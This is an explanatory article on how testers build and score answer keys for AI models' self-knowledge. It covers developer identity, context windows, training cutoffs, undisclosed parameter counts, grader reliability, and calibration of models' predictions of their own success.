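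The entry for Grok 4.1 Fast was sound in January 2026, though it looks wrong at first. According to the key, xAI developed the model and has its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. A January 2026 copy of an xAI customer agreement gives the company's address as Palo Alto, which is in the Bay Area.

In February, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI (Fortune, 2026). In May, Elon Musk said that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). On July 6, the business took the name SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX, the new owner, is a Texas corporation registered in Austin, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). So when Krishna and Jain's study appeared in August, its sentence about xAI's headquarters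 described a company that was no longer independent and no longer had that name. The people who build Grok may still work in Palo Alto, and nothing in these documents shows otherwise. But "Texas" had become a defensible answer to "Where is your company based?", and a grader using this key would probably have rejected it.

The sentence about who developed Grok 4.1 Fast has stayed more accurate because it describes something that happened in 2025, which a later merger can't change. Entries about the past are generally less likely to become outdated than entries about the present, so a tester who wants a key to last should prefer "Which company developed you?" to "Which company owns you?"

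The new name should still go into the key as a variant. The company's own website, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, presents Grok as the flagship product of SpaceXAI, while the GitHub page on which SpaceXAI publishes its code still offers a toolkit for "the xAI API". Grok 4.1 Fast dates from 2025, and Musk announced the new name only in May 2026, so the model could not have learned it in training. A key that accepted only "SpaceXAI" would fail the model for being older than the name. A key for Grok 4.1 Fast in autumn 2026 might look like this:

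| Question | Accepted answers | Evidence | Likely to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company developed you? | xAI, SpaceXAI | The company's documents from before and after the change of name | Only by adding new names |
| Which company owns your developer? | SpaceX | The purchase in February 2026 | Yes |
| Which country is your developer from? | United States | The Palo Alto address and SpaceX's registration in Austin | No |
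| Where does your developer have its headquarters? | Leave this question out | Palo Alto in January 2026, with a parent company registered in Austin since February | Yes |

New releases can make an entry obsolete much faster than mergers do. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, M2.1 before the end of the year and M2.5 in February 2026. By August, Krishna and Jain were testing M2.7. The answer to "What is your developer's latest model?" changed at least three times in ten months. Even a key with no such questions becomes wrong if a tester copies it from one version to the next without changing the model's name.

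Each entry in a key should include the date the tester last checked it, and the tester should also record the date of the model's replies. If a company changes its name between those dates, later readers can see which entries to check. The tester should also keep the old key when making a new one, since without it nobody can tell whether a model's score fell because its replies changed or because the key did.

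### Replies that are neither right nor wrong

Models often avoid the question, hedge or answer in the voice of an invented character. Krishna and Jain found that the labels "success" and "failure" did not fit such replies, so their grader chooses from four verdicts. It reads the whole conversation, which can include up to three follow-up questions after an evasive reply. The examples below are invented and assume the model is Qwen3.5-Plus.

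| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The identity matches the key | "I am Qwen3.5-Plus" |
| 1 | The identity is wrong and the model claims it directly | "I am Claude" |
| 2 | The identity is wrong, but the model hedges or speaks hypothetically or in a role | "If I had to guess, I would say Anthropic made me" |
| −1 | The model gives no clear identity | "Companies such as Google and OpenAI build assistants like me" |

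From these verdicts Krishna and Jain calculate two rates. If n(v) is the number of conversations with verdict v and N is the total, then

strict rate = n(1) / N

lenient rate = (n(1) + n(2)) / N

Both rates measure how often a model gives a false identity, so lower is better, but they don't show how often it gives the true one. If one model correctly identifies itself in all 120 of its conversations and another avoids the question in all 120, both models get 0% on both rates. A test of self-knowledge needs the share of correct identifications, n(0)/N, which is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

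Any key that only checks for contradictions, including the one behind Lee and colleagues' loose score, gives credit for noncommittal replies. If c, w and u are the shares of replies that are correct, wrong and noncommittal, counting correct replies gives a score of c, while counting replies without contradictions gives 1 − w, which equals c + u. Li and colleagues' classification of identity errors is stricter. It includes "profile confusion", in which a model describes itself incompletely, for example as an advanced AI system without a name or developer. An evasive reply can therefore count as an error, although their experiment concentrated on explicit false claims.

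Some replies contain both a right and a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues found that most of Phi-4's replies named either Microsoft alone or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not flag the replies naming both, because these did not strictly violate their criteria. Under Krishna and Jain's rule, a direct wrong claim outweighs a correct one, so their grader would presumably have given verdict 1 to any claim that OpenAI had helped develop Phi-4. This rule is better suited to a question about who developed a model, because a key that accepted any reply containing the right name would give credit for listing every company. But it also penalizes a model for a mistake it later corrects, because the grader gives one verdict for the whole conversation.

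The two studies also disagree about fiction. In one reply, DeepSeek-V3 wrote lines for a character called ChatGPT, who credited OpenAI as its developer. Lee and colleagues call this a false alarm, since such a character would naturally say that. Under Krishna and Jain's rules, a story that the model wrote itself and that names a real but wrong developer gets verdict 2, and the lenient rate counts it. Lee and colleagues have the stronger case if the aim is to test self-knowledge, because a model that writes a line for a character isn't making a claim about itself.

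Krishna and Jain's instructions also don't specify which of the four numbers to give when a model names a developer that doesn't exist, although they explain that an invented persona does not reveal who really made the model. One grader could reasonably choose −1 because the reply identifies no real company, and another could choose 1 because the claim is false.

### How reliable the grader is

A program that searches for a name is fast and consistent, but it can easily misgrade a reply. If the key is "Qwen", it would mark "I am not Qwen, I am Claude" as correct. People grade more accurately but are too slow for thousands of replies, so most studies use another language model as the grader. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Krishna and Jain used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

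Lee and colleagues checked their grader by hand on 100 randomly chosen cases from each of eight groups of results, covering four models. Under the loose score, the human check agreed with the grader's flags in 78% of cases for Qwen-Max, 82% for DeepSeek-V3, 83% for GLM-4-Plus and 90% for Phi-4. Under the strict score, it agreed in 96% to 100% of cases. Much of the difference came from fictional replies, like the one with the ChatGPT character, which appear to contradict the model's statement if the grader misses that they are fiction.

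For replies that the grader had not flagged, the order was reversed, and the human check matched the grader in 95% to 99% of cases under the loose score and 91% to 98% under the strict one. So the strict score raised fewer false alarms but seems to have missed slightly more. High agreement shows only that the grader applied its list correctly. If a DeepSeek model claims to be Gemini, a person applying the same list will agree with the grader not to flag the reply, and both will miss the false claim.

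A tester can use such a check to correct a score. Suppose the grader flags a share r of the replies, people agree with a share P of the flags, and they agree with a share N of the decisions not to flag. The corrected share of contradictions is then

r · P + (1 − r) · (1 − N)

The first term counts the flags that were right, and the second adds the contradictions that the grader missed. For DeepSeek-V3, the loose score was 0.34, with P = 0.82 and N = 0.98. The corrected score is 0.34 × 0.82 + 0.66 × 0.02, or about 0.29. If the hand-checked cases were typical of the rest, the loose score was about five percentage points too high. The size of the correction differs between models because P differs, so a grader can distort a comparison even if it applies the same rules to every reply.

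Krishna and Jain cannot make this correction because, as they acknowledge, they collected no human labels and relied on their grader for every verdict. When they checked some results by hand, they found that the grader had been inconsistent in choosing between verdict 1, a direct false claim, and verdict 2, an indirect one. This makes their strict rate less trustworthy, because it counts only one of those verdicts. The lenient rate counts both, so confusing them does not affect it. Other mistakes, such as marking a correct identity as false, would affect both rates, and without human labels there is no way to tell how common they were.

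Grading errors do the most harm when a single flagged reply is enough to fail a model. Li and colleagues had 77 questions and stopped questioning a model as soon as their grader found one case of identity confusion. Suppose the grader wrongly flags just 1% of truthful replies, independently each time. The chance that a model answers all 77 questions truthfully and still fails is

1 − 0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.54

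With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the risk would be about 7%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some models repeat the same sentence whenever anyone asks who they are, and a grader that grades the sentence correctly once will probably do so again. The true risk is therefore probably below 54%, but nobody can calculate it without checking the grader. The grader flagged seven of the 27 models, and each session stopped at the first flag, so a person could have checked every flag by reading seven replies.

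## Facts that developers keep private or state in more than one way

If a developer has never published a fact, the tester has no answer to put in the key, and the grader has nothing to compare a reply with. Developers that don't release a model's weights often don't publish its size either. Context limits and training cutoffs are more often public, but in several versions. When each version is correct under its own definition, the tester has to decide which one answers the question.

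### Architecture and size

An open-weight model's configuration file gives the network type and the number of layers, and the model's weights are stored in tables whose dimensions are visible. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, also called parameters, and the model's size is the total across all its tables. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters according to its name, and a tester can check this by counting them.

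Developers quote two parameter counts for a mixture-of-experts model, a total and an "active" number, because the model uses only part of its weights to process each token. By the usual naming convention, Google's DiffusionGemma 26B A4B has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. A tester who wants one answer should ask for the total.

A tester can't count the parameters of a closed model. The model details in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for a model released in September 2026, cover its inputs and outputs, context window and knowledge cutoff, but not its architecture or number of parameters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens and that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The second statement gives a tester a firm answer to "Which model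 are you built on?", a question that has to be left blank in the answer key for Writer's Palmyra X5.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent broad survey of what companies disclose, and it covers models from before 2026. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses a model's basic properties and whether it describes the architecture in detail. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues treat the fall as a real decline in openness, but some of it may come from a harder test, because they had rewritten the indicators. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), confirms that they made several of them harder to meet.

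The index also shows that developers can release a model's weights while disclosing little else about it. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A tester can get an exact parameter count from a DeepSeek model's weights but may have no source for its training data cutoff.

European law requires developers to document more than they publish. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of the AI Act, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. These bodies must keep it confidential. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, including the architecture, the number of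 parameters and the length of the context window. Developers who make the weights, architecture and usage information public under a free licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply, and its *Model Documentation Form* specifies who gets which facts:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
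|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the architecture | yes | yes | yes |
| Total number of parameters | to at least two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Maximum input size | yes | no | yes |

The highest range is "more than a trillion". So the AI Office can get the exact figure for an answer key entry that an outside tester has to leave blank. A tester whose company builds on the model may get the range, though perhaps only in confidence.

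The architecture entry may not be very informative. The form recommends about 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so if a key accepts this answer, "What is your architecture?" is close to a constant-key question.

### How much text a model can take in

OpenAI lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but a maximum input of 922,000. The difference is the 128,000 tokens that the model can produce in reply, because the window has to hold both input and output. The literal answer to "How much text can you take in?" is therefore 922,000 tokens, while the literal answer to "What is your context window?" is 1,050,000. Few testers would want to fail a model for confusing the two, but they would have to if the answer key accepted only one exact number.

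The gap becomes much wider when people use a model through a product. For GPT-5.5, an earlier model, ScriptByAI (2026), a website with guides to AI tools, gives a window of up to 1,050,000 tokens for developers who call the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI set lower limits in ChatGPT:

| Access to GPT-5.5 | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|
| API | up to 1,050,000 |
| ChatGPT, Thinking mode, Pro plan | 400,000, of which 272,000 for input |
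| ChatGPT, Thinking mode, other paid plans | 256,000, of which 128,000 for input |
| ChatGPT, Instant mode, Pro or Enterprise plan | 128,000 |
| ChatGPT, Instant mode, Plus or Business plan | 32,000 |
| ChatGPT, Instant mode, free | 16,000 |

The largest figure is about 66 times the smallest. The limits also change over time. By September 2026, instant models had 27,000 tokens on the free plan and 54,000 on Plus, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*. Limits can vary by cloud provider as well as by plan. Anthropic noted that one of its Opus models had a window of 200,000 tokens on Microsoft Foundry, a fifth of what its recent Opus models usually offer.

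Open-weight models can have this problem too. A model's configuration file normally states the longest input it supports, but a company that hosts the model can set a lower limit to save memory. The figure in the file is then wrong for that company's endpoint, although it is still correct for the weights.

None of these figures measures how well a model uses the text it accepts. A model can take in a million tokens and still overlook a sentence in the middle. A tester could hide facts in longer and longer documents and record the greatest length at which the model still answers, say, 90% of questions about them correctly. The result depends on the task as well as the threshold, since finding one sentence is easier than comparing twenty. Anthropic lists long context among the areas where it tested Claude Opus 5, separately from the limit in the model's specifications.

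Suppose such a test puts the useful length for GPT-5.5 at 300,000 tokens (an invented number). A user on the Plus plan who asks GPT-5.5 in Thinking mode "How much text can you take in?" could get three correct answers. "About a million tokens" is true of the released version, "256,000, including my reply" is true of the product the user has, and "about 300,000 before I start missing things" is true of the model's performance. A grader using a key with only the first answer would reject the reply that is most useful to this user.

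If "you" means the named version, the tester can remove most of the ambiguity by asking, "What is the maximum number of input tokens that your developer's API accepts in one request?" The question is clumsy, but the tester can look up the answer on a specifications page. To get a key for the useful input length, the tester has to run the model.

### When the training text ends

Anthropic has published two cutoffs for many of its models. The training data cutoff is the date of the latest data used, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so a model trained soon after the event has seen relatively little about it. The table shows how far apart the two dates can be. Its figures for Sonnet 4.5 come from a 2025 Anthropic page.

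| Model | Training data ends | Reliable knowledge ends | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | January 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | none |

A tester who copies dates from another of the company's pages will mix dates from the two columns. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for customers, uses the phrase "trained on data up until" for every model, but the date it gives for Haiku 4.5, July 2025, is the end of the training data, while the date it gives for Sonnet 4.6, August 2025, is the end of reliable knowledge. With a key based on this page, Haiku would pass for giving its training data cutoff and Sonnet would fail for doing the same. By October 2026, Anthropic's models overview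 referred readers to a separate site, the company's Transparency Hub, for both dates.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes the latest date on which they collected any of it. OpenAI reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's data dates from as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before the release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, the month the model came out. These dates are later than the cutoffs that the companies' customers see. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the usual cutoff for Opus 5 as May 2026.

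| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Web crawling ends | Latest training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | about May 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

OpenAI also trained Astra on text generated by its earlier models and on examples of office work that it commissioned from professionals. Either could date from August without mentioning anything that happened that month, although OpenAI does not say which data came last. A model that answers "April 2026" to "When does your training data end?" is giving the date its developer advertises, but a grader using the legal summary as its key would mark the answer wrong by more than three months.

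The same summary could mislead a tester about later models. OpenAI applies its statements about the types and quantities of training data to all later releases in Astra's lifecycle, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* already lists a GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI doesn't mention dates when it extends those statements, so a tester shouldn't copy "August 2026" into the key for GPT-6.2. A developer may also publish two release dates for the same model. Anthropic's summary lists July 23 as the date Claude Opus 5 entered the EU market, while its specifications page lists July 24.

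Many models have no summary. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful ones for the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families. Enforcement began in August 2026, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, has since found 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that seem to need one and lack it, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Palmyra x6. A tester who finds no summary may only have searched in the wrong place. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* says its researchers found some summaries by accident, on pages far from the models' other documentation.

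Open weights don't help here, because the files don't record when the training text was written. In AIAL's survey, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for the transparency of its summary, lower than the C+ for GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are not public.

A tester can also estimate a cutoff from what the model knows. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced this approach and called the result an effective cutoff, which need not match the date the developer reports. The tester takes documents that people revise continually, such as encyclopedia articles, and saves each one as it stood at the end of every month. For each month t, the tester then calculates

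L(t) = −mean(log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in that month's versions. The lower L(t) is, the better the model predicts the text, so the month with the lowest value is the estimate. It applies to the documents tested, and a model may have newer news articles than encyclopedia articles.

Many closed endpoints don't return these probabilities, but a tester can ask the model about events from different months instead. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly about events in January, 55% for February, 20% for March and none for April. The cutoff is February if the tester requires half the answers to be right, and March if any knowledge counts. Because the tester chooses the threshold, a model that gives the other month isn't wrong about itself.

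The fairest key for a vague question, such as "What is your cutoff?", accepts any date that the developer has published for that model, but this makes guessing easier. For GPT-6 Astra, this key would accept April, May and August 2026, while a key for the advertised knowledge cutoff would accept only April.

### Four ways to key an undisclosed fact

When a developer publishes no figure, a tester can drop the question, accept only the reply that the fact is not public, rely on an outside estimate, or ask the developer in confidence. Suppose a closed model has 1.2 trillion parameters, its developer has never said so, and the model replies "I have 1.2 trillion parameters." The model might have learned the figure from a leaked document in its training text, found it in a system prompt, or produced a plausible number that happens to be right. The table compares this reply with two others, assuming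 an outside estimate of 300 to 900 billion parameters.

| Key | "1.2 trillion" (true) | "400 billion" (false) | "That is not public" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question dropped | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Only "not public" accepted | wrong | wrong | right |
| Outside estimate | wrong | right | no figure given |
| Figure from the developer | right | wrong | no figure given |

Dropping the question is the only option that never marks a reply wrongly and needs nobody's cooperation. But it loses evidence, because a model that confidently invents a figure for its own size is scored the same as one that says it doesn't know. If the tester drops the question only for closed models, open and closed models no longer take the same test, which can distort a ranking.

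Accepting only "not public" marks invented figures wrong. Most of the sizes that closed models give for themselves are probably invented, and users are better off without them. But the key then records only whether the developer has published the size. A model could pass because its training text showed that OpenAI rarely discloses sizes, even if it has no information about itself. A model that gives its true size is marked wrong, and the tester can't detect the error. The entry also becomes wrong once the developer publishes the figure, and a model trained on older text will still give the old answer.

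Testers who use "that is not public" as the key have to decide which other answers to accept. "I don't know" means that the model lacks the figure, while "I can't share that" implies that it has the figure and is withholding it, perhaps on instructions. Neither means that the figure is not public, and graders will treat these answers inconsistently without a rule. It is cleaner to leave the question out of the self-knowledge score and report separately how often each model states a figure that nobody outside the company can confirm.

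An answer key based on an outside estimate can mark a false answer right and a truthful one wrong, as it does in the table. Even the careful method described earlier, which infers a model's size from the obscure facts it gets right, gives only a range, and a tester who widens that range to be safe will accept more made-up answers. Careless estimates are worse. BestHub's *What’s Inside GPT‑6’s ‘Spud’ Release?* gives GPT-6 5 to 6 trillion parameters and a context window of two million tokens, but OpenAI's figure for the window of GPT-6 Astra is about half that. If the article describes the same model, the one figure that can be checked is wrong, which is a good reason to ignore the parameter count. Such rumours can also end up in a later model's training text, and a key based on them would then give the model credit for repeating them.

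A grader needs the developer's own figure to mark "1.2 trillion" right. Asking developers for information sometimes works. The transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, and they released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. A year later, however, its researchers had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. If a developer shares a figure in confidence, the tester can't publish the model's replies with their marks, because a tick beside "1.2 trillion" would reveal it. Readers then have to trust a key they can't see, supplied by a company with an interest in the score.

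And a private key only establishes that the reply is correct. Let s be the share of models that know their size, and g the chance that a model without this knowledge happens to give the right figure. If models that know their size always state it, the chance that a correct reply reflects knowledge is

s / (s + (1 − s) · g)

Suppose one model in a hundred knows its size. If the developer shares only which of the form's eight ranges is correct, and an ignorant model picks one at random, g is 1/8 and the chance that a model answering correctly knows its size is about 7%. If the developer shares the figure to two significant digits, and an ignorant model guesses it correctly one time in a hundred, the chance rises to about 50%. These inputs are invented, but under any similar assumptions an exact figure is much more useful to the tester than a range. To get beyond even odds, the tester would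 also have to ask the developer whether the figure appears anywhere in the model's training text or system prompt.

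## Capability questions and keys that have to be measured

For questions about capabilities, the tester often has to produce the answer key by experiment, because nobody knows whether a model can fix a particular bug until somebody has asked it to try. By contrast, a developer knows its model's size even if it keeps the figure private.

Some questions that start with "Can you" have answer keys that can be written without an experiment. "Can you search the web?" is about access, and the answer depends on the tools that the caller supplies in the session, so a tester who writes the request can read the answer from it. "Would you solve this problem?" is about performance, and its key has to be measured by experiment.

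Tools can change the answer to a performance question too. A model that often gets ten-digit multiplications wrong will rarely do so if it can run code, so the correct answer to "Can you multiply these numbers?" depends on whether it has that tool. A list of tools can also overstate what a model can do. If the search service rejects every query, a model with a search tool still can't search the web. One trial search would reveal this, but the tester still has to decide whether the key records which tools the model has or what it can do with them.

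### Keys that assume all language models have the same limits

A single answer key for all language models would save the tester from measuring each one, but it would go out of date as models gained abilities the key assumed they lacked, such as seeing images, looking up the news or doing long arithmetic.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether models can learn about themselves by introspection, includes the question "Do you have knowledge of news from the last 90 days?" as an example of something an honest model could report. The paper gives no key for it, but "No" would have been a safe one for models without tools. That key still works for some recent models. GPT-6 Astra came out four months after its advertised knowledge cutoff, so "No" was the right answer at release for the model alone. But a model with a search tool can read this morning's news, and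 a user who asks the question probably wants to know that. A tester can separate what the model knows from what it can look up by asking "Without searching, do you know any news from the last 90 days?" and "Can you find news from the last 90 days?"

For image input, rewording doesn't fix the old key, because "No" is wrong for any model that accepts images, as Anthropic's current models do. Such a model may still answer "No" if it has learned from old text that language models cannot see, and the old key would mark that wrong answer correct.

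Performance also varies between models. Binder and colleagues treat the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" as true only of a model that is bad at such multiplication. The answer therefore has to be measured for each model, and a single key cannot cover language models in general.

### How to measure a key

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. In one conversation, they showed a model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked it to estimate, from 0% to 100%, its chance of solving it correctly in one attempt. In another, they gave the same model the task to solve and checked its program. The result is the key for that task, and the gap between the prediction and the result is the error.

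The model must be asked about its ability and given the task in separate conversations. If it can see its own attempt, it may judge the attempt, which is a different skill from knowing in advance what it can do. Li and colleagues also separate the two in *AwarenessBench*, but they run the attempt first. They accept "No" if the model failed, and they repeat each question five times and average the results.

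Repetition matters because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If its true success rate is r and the tester runs it n times, the measured rate typically misses r by about

√( r(1 − r) / n )

If a model solves a task 60% of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 22 percentage points with five attempts and 5 points with a hundred.

Some tests need a yes or a no in the key, so the tester has to turn several attempts into one verdict. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether to solve a question or hand it to a stronger system. They gave each model five attempts at every question. For open-ended mathematics, one correct answer was enough for the key to say that the model could solve it. For multiple-choice science they required three, because a guess succeeds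 more often there. The rule makes a large difference:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Key says "can solve" if one of five is right | Key says "can solve" if three of five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (a random guess among four options) | 76% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 30% | 83% of the time | 16% of the time |
| 60% | 99% of the time | 68% of the time |

If a model solves a task 30% of the time but says "No, I can't solve this", its answer would usually be wrong under the lenient rule and right under the strict one. Yang and colleagues therefore say that their labels define capability under a particular sampling procedure. If the key records the success rate instead, the tester doesn't have to choose between the rules and can ask the model for its probability of success.

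### Scoring a prediction

The usual way to score a probability is with the Brier score. If p is the predicted chance of success and o is 1 when the attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is the average of (p − o)² over all attempts. Zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose that model A predicts 0.9 for every task in a set and each attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Its expected score is

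0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

Model B predicts 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, which gives

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

Model B is half as capable as model A but knows its own limits better. Its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it succeeds. For a model that makes the same prediction throughout, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

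(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on the success rate, and it is largest for a model that succeeds half the time. This second part makes raw Brier scores treacherous, as an invented model C shows:

| Model | Prediction | Success rate | Calibration error | Part due to the success rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
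| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Model C has the best score, although it underestimates its success rate by 25 points and model B's prediction is exactly right. This is because model C almost always succeeds, so its outcomes vary little.

Running each task several times reduces this problem. If the tester compares the prediction p with the success rate over n attempts, the expected squared error is (p − r)² + r(1 − r)/n, where r is the model's true success rate. With five attempts per task, the expected error is 0.138 for model A, 0.042 for B and 0.072 for C, so B, the calibrated model, now has the lowest error.

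A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which tasks it will solve. Suppose it reliably solves three tasks out of ten and always fails the other seven. If it predicts 0.3 for all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which tasks to trust it with. If it predicts 0.8 for the three and 0.1 for the seven, its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.019. Researchers usually measure this ability to tell tasks apart with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and rises to 1 if every success received a higher prediction than every failure.

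### How well models predict their own success

Work on this question goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a question. The models generally did this well but were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models about multi-step software repairs instead of factual questions. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Before any attempt, each model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It could read the code but not run or edit it. The last column below shows r(1 − r), the score each model would have received if it had given its overall success rate,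 r, as every estimate.

| Model | Average prediction | Tasks solved | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for always predicting r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models would have scored better by giving the same well-chosen number for every task. The estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 did seem to partly reflect which tasks were harder, but with 100 tasks the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

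Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after showing the model a finished repair, and found that the wording of the request changed the scores. When told to look for bugs before estimating, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its predictions by an average of 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for those that didn't. Its calibration improved, but it was no better at telling good repairs from bad ones, and a tester could have achieved the same result by subtracting a constant from its predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its predictions by 8 points for working repairs and 16 for failed ones, which suggests that looking for bugs gave it information about whether a repair worked, though the difference could be due to chance.

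Barkan and colleagues found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident on the Python tasks. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience helps by offering each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a faulty one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and then learned the result of any work it had done. Half the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. By the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and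 its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at picking the right contracts.

For this experiment, Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed, and they adjusted the set for two models released later. The measured answer key was therefore the same for every model, as was the difficulty of the tasks. This selection excluded the other 676 tasks, where the models' abilities differed and a correct prediction would have been the most informative about the particular model.

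### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Testers can also measure behaviour other than success. Binder and colleagues asked models about small details of their own replies. For example, they asked a model for the next animal in a list and, in a separate conversation, what the second character of its reply would have been. The key is "a" for a model that replies "cat" and "e" for a model that replies "bear".

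Untrained models were hardly better at this than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new datasets. To check whether the models were using information that only they had, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is the key | Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
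|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain this, because the weaker model also predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had some privileged access to their own behaviour.

The researchers then changed the answer key by training GPT-4o further on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked GPT-4o to predict its behaviour in cases where the training had changed it. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, even though the additional training had included no questions about itself. A tester using the old key would have scored these predictions against the model's behaviour before the additional training.

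The advantage disappeared on some tasks. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", with 76.5% accuracy against 74.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. They trained three smaller models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer, and compared how well each predicted itself and the others. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted itself better than the other did. This doesn't refute the advantage Binder and colleagues found earlier, because the models and questions were different. Zeng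 and colleagues asked what would change a model's answer, which is close to the "Are you sure?" task, where Binder and colleagues also found no advantage. The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest for short replies that a model might work out internally before answering.

Zeng and colleagues' wider benchmark has nine tasks, and the keys for all of them are measured on the model being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem, but after the testers inserted a short misleading statement, it answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts. When they showed it both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer, it answered no. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its program would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five programs did.

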